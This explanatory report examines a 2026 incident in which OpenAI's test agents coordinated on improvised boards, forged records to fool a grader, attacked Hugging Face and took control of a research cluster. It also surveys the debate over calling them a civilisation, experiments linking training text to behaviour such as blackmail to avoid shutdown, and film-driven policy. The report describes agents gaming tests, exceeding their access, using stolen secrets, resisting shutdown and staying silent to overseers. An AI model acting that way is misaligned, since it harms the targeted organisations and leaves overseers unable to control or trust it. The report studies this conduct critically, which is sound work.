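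### How far each group resembled a society

| Feature | Moltbook | OpenAI's message boards | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Many posts, few exchanges | Questions, replies and long collaborations | Requests, answers and warnings |
| Specialisation | Little sign of it | Coordinators, recruiters and teams | Little sign of it |
| Shared norms | Common phrases, possibly prompted by people | Holds, vetoes and ownership, often broken | Shared ways of naming and backing up pages |
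| Memory that outlasts members | Posts stay online, but few agents built on them | Handovers, shared files and reuse by later groups | Answers and backups for later agents |
| Common goals | None visible | Fooling the same grader | Answering the same questions in time |

The agents on OpenAI's boards clearly qualify as an AI society. The wiki agents come close because each could use answers that others had found, but their posts contain nothing like PHASEONE[big]'s assignments. Moltbook had the most members but the weakest claim to being a society. Whether any of these groups was a "civilisation" is a separate question.

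The group at OpenAI was still a narrow kind of society. Investigators followed it for less than a week, and it depended throughout on computers that OpenAI controlled. Its members lacked the varied interests of a population, and they shared a goal mostly because OpenAI had given them all the same test. They were not a single mind either, since each had its own task and some hesitated before risking it for the others.

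The contrast with Moltbook suggests that putting many agents in one place is not enough to organise them, and a shared obstacle may matter more. But the groups also differed in their models, training, instructions and owners, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Researchers could test this by giving identical agents a shared message board and varying only whether their tasks overlap.

### What training and the tests contributed

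OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also taught its leading models to communicate through an official tool, and thinks the improvised boards grew out of that training. The incident therefore cannot show that any large group of AI agents would organise itself this way. Over one training run, unauthorised messages did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as passing on data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

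In later trials, the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public products. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests never joined the main board. The figure of over 90% joining the attack applies only to agents that had found the board and were active during the attack, many of them stuck on impossible tasks.

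The behaviour still matters outside the laboratory. OpenAI wants persistent, cooperative agents because they can finish long and difficult jobs, and its competitors have the same reason to build them.

The agents were pursuing assigned tasks, so their behaviour is not evidence that they wanted power or were hostile to people. They were not simply obeying either, since they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. In the sample that Wijk and colleagues checked for refusals, only one agent refused to take part. Across all the records, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents count as rogue AI because nobody effectively stopped them for days.

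The surviving record is detailed for one week in July and patchy for the rest. Wijk and colleagues had the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. They estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the relevant messages on the main board. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company set a scope that excluded the earlier activity in training. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that outside investigators depend on the company's goodwill for access (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

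There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and warned that it may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. About 7% of the records also contained small passages that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the grader.

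The researchers who studied the wiki saw the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them. They can therefore show that agents shared answers, but they can say much less about why an agent helped others when it gained nothing itself.

Outsiders knew little about the break-in in early August. A New York Times article, republished as The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), described "an agent powered by two OpenAI models" that escaped and roamed the internet for days, but about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

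## The dispute over calling AI agents a civilisation

Some of the first news reports about the break-in at Hugging Face described a single escaped machine. Scientific American wrote of "an autonomous agent" that had escaped from a test. According to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned us. A different picture took over at the end of August 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent three days reading the long reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, and he retold them in an essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which describes three "secret AI civilizations", each forming after the previous one collapsed.

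Critics objected to the word "civilization" and to the human terms throughout the essay. People were soon also arguing, often in the same post, about whether the agents were conscious, whether they had really worked together and how dangerous they were.

### Philip and Alexander

Patel's first civilisation is the message board that agents improvised during training in May and June, and his second is the group that attacked Hugging Face in July. His third is a group of agents, running a newer model, that found the abandoned board after 13 July. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a set of linked computers that ran test environments. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machines that other agents connected to for their tests.

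Wijk and colleagues did not investigate anything after 13 July, so the public knows about this takeover only from OpenAI. Patel thought the takeover was the most alarming part of the story. He wrote that the agents might have copied their own weights out of the company, though he doubted it. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon replied that the computers the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights, and Patel added the correction.

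Patel tells all this as an epic, describing the agents as "giddy with excitement" when they find the board. Patel calls those that risk their own tasks to help the group "kamikaze watchers" and "brave comrades", and treats the end of an agent's run as its death. Patel casts PHASEONE10841, which started the main board, as Philip of Macedon, and PHASEONE[big], which took over as coordinator, as Alexander the Great.

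Some of these comparisons fit the record better than others. The agents of Patel's third civilisation did inherit something, because they reused messages and methods that the Hugging Face attackers had left behind. But the attackers probably inherited only habits from training, since OpenAI had wiped the earlier board. The comparison with Alexander fits less well, because PHASEONE[big] could not make anyone obey. Describing the agents as having a king also brings back part of the single-mind picture, because it explains what hundreds of agents did by one leader's ambition.

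The phrase spread within days. Envisioning's *Agent Civilization* (2026), a glossary entry dated 30 August, defines the term as a lasting, self-organising collective with its own norms and infrastructure. The next day Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, his newsletter on AI research, called the attack a wake-up call because AI systems might coordinate better than people and much faster. By early September the argument had reached the conservative press, in Blaze Media's *Now they're saying the AIs built 'secret civilizations'* (2026), and general-interest sites, in mitú's *Did AI Agents Really Form a 'Civilization'?*

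Readers also compared the agents with fiction, but not always with *The Terminator*. Newport mentioned that one of his sons happened to be reading *Prey*, Crichton's novel about a swarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real", meaning fiction by people who have long expected AI to break free. These are only a few writers, but they chose different stories once they knew there had been hundreds of agents.

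### Prompts in a loop

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport tried to make the agents less mysterious. He explained that an agent of this kind is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, including a summary of what has happened so far, and then carries out the answer. After many rounds the summary becomes long and muddled, so the program can hand one step to a second loop, which starts with a clean prompt and returns its result. Newport originally presented a "swarm" as little more than a way of keeping prompts short.

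Many coding assistants work that way, but the agents in July had separate tasks and no manager, as readers pointed out to Newport in the comments. On 1 September he added a correction saying that the company had run many hundreds of independent loops, each of which directed few others or none. He also relayed other commentators' point that OpenAI had tuned the model to cooperate, so messages between the loops were perhaps to be expected.

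The correction matters because it removes the chain of command from Newport's account and leaves a group that organised itself, which is much of what had impressed Patel. Newport himself had called the messages between unrelated loops the most unexpected part of the incident.

Newport's argument about the agents' words still holds after the correction. Much of the most unsettling evidence is text the agents wrote while reasoning, and he cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they reached their answers. Models are also trained on many stories about AI running amok. Newport thinks the agents were probably justifying their outputs after the fact, in phrases borrowed from those stories.

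But at least some of the text affected what agents did next. Venkatesh Rao's essay *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, written with AI assistance, describes a case from OpenAI's report. An agent had noted that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline. Although nothing but the messages had changed, the first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and went ahead.

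This shows that one agent's message can redirect another. It is harder to establish whether an agent's own commentary guides it. Rao proposes replacing the commentary with something empty, such as "working on it", to see whether the agent's later actions change. If they do, the commentary influenced them, even if it described the model's inner workings badly.

### Programs, persons and blame

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought Patel had confused a program with a person. Axios quotes his remark that agents follow their code as water runs downhill. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports his more practical objections, that describing agents in human terms could distract people from the lax isolation and testing that made the attack possible, and could persuade some that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights.

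Seth had described the underlying mistake before, in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans, and that they readily project human qualities onto things that resemble us only on the surface. People can easily make this mistake when a machine writes "OH MY GOD" on finding a message board.

Other critics pointed to the human decisions involved. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, points out that OpenAI had removed the safeguards, set tasks that no model had ever solved, left a route to the internet open and failed to watch what happened. He also objects to the figure of "1,200 agents", saying that OpenAI ran one model 1,200 times. He calls such a group a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a language model that repeats patterns from its training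 text.

The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a column republished by VUB, her university in Brussels, blames the way models are scored in training. Training strengthens whatever raises a model's score, so a scoring system that fails to detect bad behaviour can end up rewarding it. Dooms adds that OpenAI itself encouraged describing the agents in human terms, and that this earned the company admiration for what were really blunders. The economist Christian Catalini blames the race between laboratories, which gives researchers a reason to neglect anything that slows them down, including security.

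These are good explanations of why the attack was possible, but Patel's essay includes many of the same facts. It calls AI training "sloppy" and OpenAI's grader "lazy", and it says repeatedly that the staff didn't know what was going on. The critics fear that readers will remember Alexander and forget the grader. Blaze Media noticed that almost none of the outrage was about the humans who had been unaware. But the critics also spent a good deal of time on the word "civilization", and nobody on either side offered evidence that human terms make readers blame a company less.

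Seth's comparison with water is the weaker part of his case. The model started a message board because of patterns it had learned, not because a programmer had written an instruction to do so. Knowing that a computer was following its code would not have helped anyone foresee this. *Notes on a consequential few days*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of argument a "redescription fallacy", because describing a process in simpler terms does not show that it lacks a complex ability. Its author doesn't like the word "civilization" either.

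### The case for human terms

In an addendum, Patel replied that people could call the agents programs if they liked, but by OpenAI's own account these programs had gained control of a research cluster. He added that he would readily call an alien species that behaved this way a civilisation. Roon agreed, calling "agent civilization" an "apt and correct term" because the models had built up technology through joint research projects and engaged in forms of trade.

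The record contains small versions of these things. But most people would also expect a civilisation to last and to support itself, and the agents' groups did neither. "AI society" describes what they did without implying that they lasted or supported themselves.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues more modestly that human terms are useful for prediction. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because that makes its behaviour easier to understand. Saying that the chess program Stockfish is protecting its king explains a move better than saying it is multiplying numbers. Readers can likewise say that Hamlet wants justice, although he is only words on a page. Goedecke also thinks that human terms do not excuse OpenAI, because everyone would still have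 blamed the company if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face.

The agents' mistake about the grader supports him. Anyone who knew that they "believed" a grader would read their records could have guessed that they would try to falsify them, but knowing only that a program was calling a model for its next action would not have been enough.

But thinking in human terms also misled Patel. Before the reports came out, he had interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, and had doubted that AI systems could keep a conspiracy going. He expected some of them to tell, but none did. Among more than a thousand people from different backgrounds, a few informers would be likely. Salvaggio's description of one model run many times gives a better reason to expect silence, since copies with the same tendencies may all fail to speak up for the same reason.

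Rao calls the way such comparisons go wrong "narrative overcompletion". A comparison starts from a real resemblance, then picks up details from the genre that nobody observed. Leaving files for later agents does resemble inheritance, but a comparison to Philip and Alexander also implies ambition, loyalty and death. Rao's title refers to James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, who turns each ordinary errand into a heroic adventure. Rao suggests that the agents did something similar when they read a paper about their test and built an elaborate theory of a grader that wasn't there.

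### Training models on stories about AI

Researchers can test Newport's claim about science fiction by changing the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web. Each version had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

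One version was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed documents about AI, including those about fictional villains such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

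Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad action. In one, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model must choose whether to make its successor faithful to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios, but none matched the second set, which was drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each version of the model chose the bad action.

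| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI evidently affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. Adding good examples of AI behaviour made a large difference, while adding bad ones made only a small difference, and none on the textbook questions. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one.

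The experiment can't isolate the effect of films and novels. Its filter removed news and research along with fiction, and the artificial documents included scientific papers and lectures as well as film plots. A safety researcher's warning about deceptive AI might affect a model as much as HAL does. The models were also too weak to use tools, so they only chose between written answers. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

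OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, looked for effects on models' actions. The researchers started with a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini, already trained on the usual internet text. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

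On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In most of the conversation tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well. The last tests gave the models tools and tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, and on average the three copies did not differ significantly. Those coding problems resemble the July tests more closely than anything in the other experiments, and extra stories about AI made little difference to how the copies handled them. But all three copies had already read the internet's stories about AI, so the result does not show that those stories had no effect.

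Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a more encouraging result. In one of its staged tests, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail them. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, concludes that this behaviour came largely from the text the model was first trained on and that later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic then trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs acting admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and models trained on such documents continued to behave better than others during further training.

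The headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* goes further than this evidence. A fall in blackmail after training on stories about heroic AIs doesn't show that dystopian stories caused the blackmail. Anthropic also combined the stories with documents about its principles, which may have contributed more to the fall than the stories did. Researchers also reduced bad behaviour without using heroic AIs. They trained a model to give thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas, and its bad behaviour across several staged tests fell from 22% to about 3%.

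One small finding suggests that Claude was playing a part. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, the model was slightly more likely to attempt blackmail when researchers gave it another name, such as "Alex". The researchers suspected that the invented name made it act as if it were in a dramatic story.

Stories can change a model's behaviour even if they contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper reacted to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and never with users who stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

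The researchers also found that the model copied characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, more than it copied dismissive ones. Removing every killer robot from a model's training data would therefore still leave many human schemers for it to imitate. If the same pattern holds for fictional machines, the courteous HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, but nobody has tested this.

Newport's claim therefore has good support as a claim about what models say, since changing what a model reads about AI changes what it says an AI would do. The results conflict on what models do, and none of these experiments used agents trained or run as OpenAI's were. Rewards explain much of what happened in July more directly. Few films show machines forging their own work records to satisfy an examiner, so fiction is a less likely source of that behaviour. OpenAI had also trained for persistence,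 and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Stories may also matter less as training changes. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that a model first learns to play many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. It also says that longer and more intensive later training could make models less like characters. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' work, has begun to test whether good examples still help once a larger model has been trained to act as an agent.

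### Conscious, coordinated or dangerous

The agents' records cannot show whether they were conscious, because a model trained on human writing would produce excited sentences whether or not it felt anything. Seth thinks AI consciousness is extremely unlikely, while Goedecke replies that no philosophical argument has ruled it out. Patel implies that the agents were conscious when he uses the words "delighted" and "giddy", but his evidence cannot support that claim.

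The agents' behaviour is strong evidence that they coordinated. They assigned work, passed on methods and joined each other's projects. The remaining disagreement is over how surprising this was in a model trained to collaborate. Rao separates three kinds of independence that both sides tended to confuse. The agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a goal of their own. Patel's talk of conquerors suggests that they did, while the phrase "prompts in a loop" makes it easy to overlook their planning.

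Danger depends on what agents can do and what they can reach, and neither requires consciousness. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whom Rao cites, argues that an attack shows how capable a system is only relative to the defences it faced, and OpenAI's were poor. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though no one has a scale for measuring that. Alex Mallen, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that AI cheating used to resemble students looking at an answer sheet, but was now more like a whole class breaking into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers.

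People who reject the word "civilization" can be just as worried as those who use it. Dooms expects that the worst accident is still to come. Newport wants companies to stop running such loops unsupervised, and regulators to hold those companies liable for the damage. Patel thinks the real disagreement is over whether more capable models with similar reasons to cheat could interfere with the training of their successors. In July, agents had already taken over machines that were testing other agents.

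## How popular images reach policy and safety advocacy

Journalists have twice linked a film about a dangerous AI to a policy that a US president later signed. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. In both cases people in government were already worried about the problem, so it is hard to tell how much the film influenced the policy.

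### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

The journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library. Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into its most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off the memos and studies that led to the directive.

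The viewing itself is well documented. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described it long before Kaplan did, but put the meeting two days after the film, not four as Kaplan does. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker says that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties and that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan.

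The link to the directive is less certain. The CIA kept a September 1983 draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, along with a routing sheet. According to the routing sheet, an official on the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency. Neither the September draft nor the routing sheet mentions the film, and the government could have revised the 1977 policy without its influence.

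But the group first met less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question. According to the routing sheet, the new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, which significantly changed the policy's scope. Reagan had asked about computers, so the film may have helped widen the revision.

The NSA and the Pentagon had their own reasons to widen the directive. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer and became its main author, had worked at the NSA. He knew the agency was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. Real hackers were also in the news, and a House subcommittee held hearings that autumn on break-ins to company and government computers.

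One of the earliest warnings had come from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank. In 1967 he wrote that anyone with the right skills could break into a network whose users connected from unprotected places. The Pentagon took little notice. Years later, Lasker and his co-writer asked Ware whether a teenager could plausibly reach a military computer by telephone. Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. His warning reached the president through a film he had advised on. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this kind of influence "the WarGames effect".

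The film probably prompted Reagan's question and made him willing to listen to officials who were already worried. It is less likely to have shaped the directive's contents, since Latham and the NSA knew far more about the problem than the screenwriters did.

The directive also did not address rogue AI. An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* names foreign states, terrorists and criminals as those who might exploit weak systems, and does not mention computers that launch missiles. Reagan and his officials responded to the film's story of a boy who breaks into a computer, rather than to the machine that keeps trying to start a war. Congress did the same. According to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer quoted by MEL Magazine, committees watched clips from *WarGames* while preparing the first federal laws against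 hacking.

Films rarely have this much effect. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that films did not change Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. In The Washington Times (2018), someone who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan called *WarGames* the only one known to have affected his thinking as president.

### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

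The evidence for the second case is a single remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Fortune (2023) published the remark in an Associated Press report on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. Two days later, another Fortune article said the film "helped inspire" the order, which is more than Reed had claimed.

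Work on AI policy began months before the film opened in July. In *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, Levy (2024) describes how Biden's science adviser brought a laptop into the Oval Office that March to show him what AI could do, and attributes the order to the shock of ChatGPT. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was worried enough that spring to invite critics of the technology industry to the White House. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and former president Barack Obama helped write the policy, as Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

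Reed's examples of what had alarmed Biden were fake pictures of the president and his dog, and software that can copy a voice from a three-second recording. The order accordingly dealt with labels for AI-generated content. It also covered privacy, discrimination and workers' rights, which have little to do with the Entity. The part closest to the film required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, but the White House had already obtained voluntary safety promises from the large companies.

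The film therefore deserves very little credit. It may have made an existing worry more vivid, and it gave reporters a good anecdote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The quarrel over the Terminator

Campaigners on AI risk disagree about whether films help them. Emilia Javorsky is futures director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complains that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." She objects that people imagine a scheming machine, while real AI systems have no malevolence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint about journalists' pictures in 2018. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of them will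 find the subject ridiculous.

A writer called skluug disagreed in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. In skluug's view, the case for concern has two steps: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* has both. Skluug argued that campaigners who deny the resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity will confuse their audience or make it suspicious, and will also have told people that a good way of understanding the danger is stupid.

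Critics of the comparison with Skynet usually object that Skynet is malicious, while a real AI would be indifferent. skluug replies that they have misremembered the Terminator films, in which Skynet attacks to protect itself, much as one would expect from the argument about power-seeking. skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet is not very clever, since people stand a chance against it, but a cleverer AI would make the real danger worse than the one in the films.

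skluug also accuses campaigners of reasoning backwards. They don't want to sound crazy, *The Terminator* sounds crazy, and so they say that AI risk is nothing like it. skluug calls this dishonest, though not deliberately so, and thinks it is bad strategy too. People find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and a campaigner who believes that this could happen will have to say so eventually.

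The argument works well against people who share Yudkowsky's view of a single AI that outgrows all control. It works less well for other theories of catastrophe. skluug points out that one of Paul Christiano's scenarios, in which AI systems seek influence, also includes machines that control armies, and Christiano confirmed this. But nobody goes to war in Critch's production web, and colluding pricing programs don't resemble Skynet. Like Skynet, the group that attacked Hugging Face resisted control to get what it was after, but a viewer expecting *The Terminator* would have looked for one machine with a plan against humanity.

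Some campaigners compare real AI developments to *The Terminator*. David Krueger, who runs a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wrote in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) that people were creating "a Terminator-style scenario" by developing autonomous weapons while AI systems were disobeying instructions. He described three incidents from early 2026. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

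Krueger used the incidents to argue for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. They show that agents can ignore instructions, but each involves a single agent and none involves a weapon. His comparison also joins two dangers that the film makes look like parts of one story. They have different causes, since a government builds killer robots deliberately and an agent that deletes emails is malfunctioning.

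Piper expects the comparison with *The Terminator* to make audiences laugh, while skluug expects them to recognise the danger. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction by giving readers the same warning with and without the comparison. The asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* offer some support for skluug's view. Kirby says that their scientific advisers hoped to reduce the "giggle factor", and that public hearings on asteroids followed. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, notes that people had also seen news of a real comet hitting Jupiter. He was not optimistic that other dangers could come to be taken seriously in the same way.

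The Future of Life Institute has tried to replace the stories. It has run a competition for imagined futures in which AI turns out well, and helped set up a prize for television scripts. One competition entry has digital nations without borders. Another has a centralised AI that distributes goods fairly, so a hopeful story can evidently keep a single powerful AI in charge and change only its character.

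### What the image may hide

Other critics think the image does harm even when campaigners use it accurately. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that people find it easier to fear an imaginary machine than to confront the companies and governments already causing harm, so attention goes to superintelligence instead of personal data, working conditions and unfair decisions by software. Krikke adds that fear of losing control of AI can help a few large companies or states gain still more power, because they can claim that only they are fit to contain it.

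The security expert Bruce Schneier has made a similar point about power. In a podcast that Schneier on Security's *Latest News* summarises, he said that many fears about AI are really fears about capitalism and concentrated ownership. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how these fears could come true without any agent rebelling. If agents can do almost any digital task, they could displace office workers and feed popular anger, while the few firms that supply them could gain unprecedented leverage over the state.

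Krikke offers no evidence that fear of superintelligence has taken attention away from these problems, and Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on people's worries in their experiments. Biden's order covered discrimination, fraud and workers' rights as well as safety tests, partly because unions and civil liberties groups had pressed for it. Krikke proposes outside audits, disclosure of very large training runs, and legal liability for AI companies, all of which many people who fear a rogue AI also want.

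Present harms from AI and a future catastrophe may also be connected. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores how harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth could worsen each other until they add up to a catastrophe. People who dismissed those harms as a distraction from catastrophic risk would then have overlooked its causes.

A more specific complaint is that the image of one hostile mind leaves people unprepared for networks of agents. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an article on Schneier's website that he did not write, names lack of imagination as perhaps the biggest obstacle. It opens with an invented disaster in July 2028:

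- A bug takes a large internet provider offline, and its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other firms.
- Agents at those firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock new customers out.
- Companies switch on their own servers. Demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts.
- Driverless cars lose their connections and pull over, which traps ambulances in traffic.
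- Millions of small investors' trading agents try to profit from the confusion, until the authorities close every market.

In the article's scenario, hundreds of people die although each agent does exactly what its owner wanted. The article argues that this is hard to picture because malign superintelligence has been the dominant story about AI risk for years. It blames AI enthusiasts for promoting that story to convince themselves and others that they can build something so clever. This is a guess about motives, and it doesn't fit people such as Yudkowsky, who want nobody to build superintelligence.

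The article gives a second reason for the neglect, unrelated to stories. Most reports on the risks of AI agents come from consultancies and cloud companies, whose clients pay for protection against attackers and against their own agents. No client will pay to protect the whole economy, so that job falls to governments, and according to the article, there is almost no serious public discussion of it among them.

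Eight months later, the break-in at Hugging Face was a real case of agents acting as a group. Unlike the agents in the cascade, these agents knowingly broke rules. The case could lead people to watch for conspiracies and miss harmless-looking agents disrupting each other. Some policymakers have begun to look beyond conspiracies. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 leaders' summit at Évian, discusses how agentic systems interacting at scale could behave unpredictably, and gives vehicle accidents as an example.

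### Rules for models and rules for groups

If the single-mind picture has shaped policy, we might expect rules to examine AI models one at a time, and most of the main rules and proposals do. According to Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, Biden's order required large developers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power to share safety tests. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

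In 2026 the White House considered going further than Biden had. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, describes reports of a planned order that would require the government to test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said companies would release models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order that followed in June made cooperation voluntary, including government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But according to an analysis in Lawfare that October, the result was a licensing system in practice.

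Hassett's comparison of AI to drugs can extend to several products used together. Drug companies study how a new medicine interacts with others, and regulators collect reports of side effects after it goes on sale. The equivalents for AI would be testing several agents together and reporting incidents. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* proposes that developers test how different models interact and publish the results, as they already do for single models. It also suggests giving each agent a universal identity, like a computer's internet address.

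The events of summer 2026 offer a rough way to compare these measures.

| Measure | What it examines | What it might have done in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | One model | Little, because most of the attackers ran an unreleased research model |
| Joint testing | Several agents at once | Revealed the message boards, if the testers had left a similar channel open |
| Agent identities | Each agent and its owner | Helped Hugging Face and the German wiki to trace their visitors |
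| Incident reporting | An event, however many agents took part | Alerted outsiders in May or June, before the attack |

Agent identities would have helped the victims most, though OpenAI might also have recognised its own agents sooner. But an identity helps only if an agent carries it and cannot use another agent's. An agent that would use stolen passwords might also use a stolen identity, so other websites would have to refuse agents without a valid one.

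Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. Krueger complained in March that AI developers had no duty to report cases like the three he described. This was true of many incidents but not all, because of EU rules and a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report critical incidents. However, California's category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI treated the German wiki as a research matter, and a company could reasonably have decided that notes in a shared folder met neither test. A useful rule would have to cover unplanned cooperation between agents before anyone is hurt.

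### Other reasons to regulate by model

There are practical reasons to start with the model, so these rules don't show that lawmakers had *The Terminator* in mind. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so regulators know whom to inspect and fine. A model also has a release date, which a loose collection of agents lacks. And when a developer corrects a model, the correction can reach every instance the developer runs.

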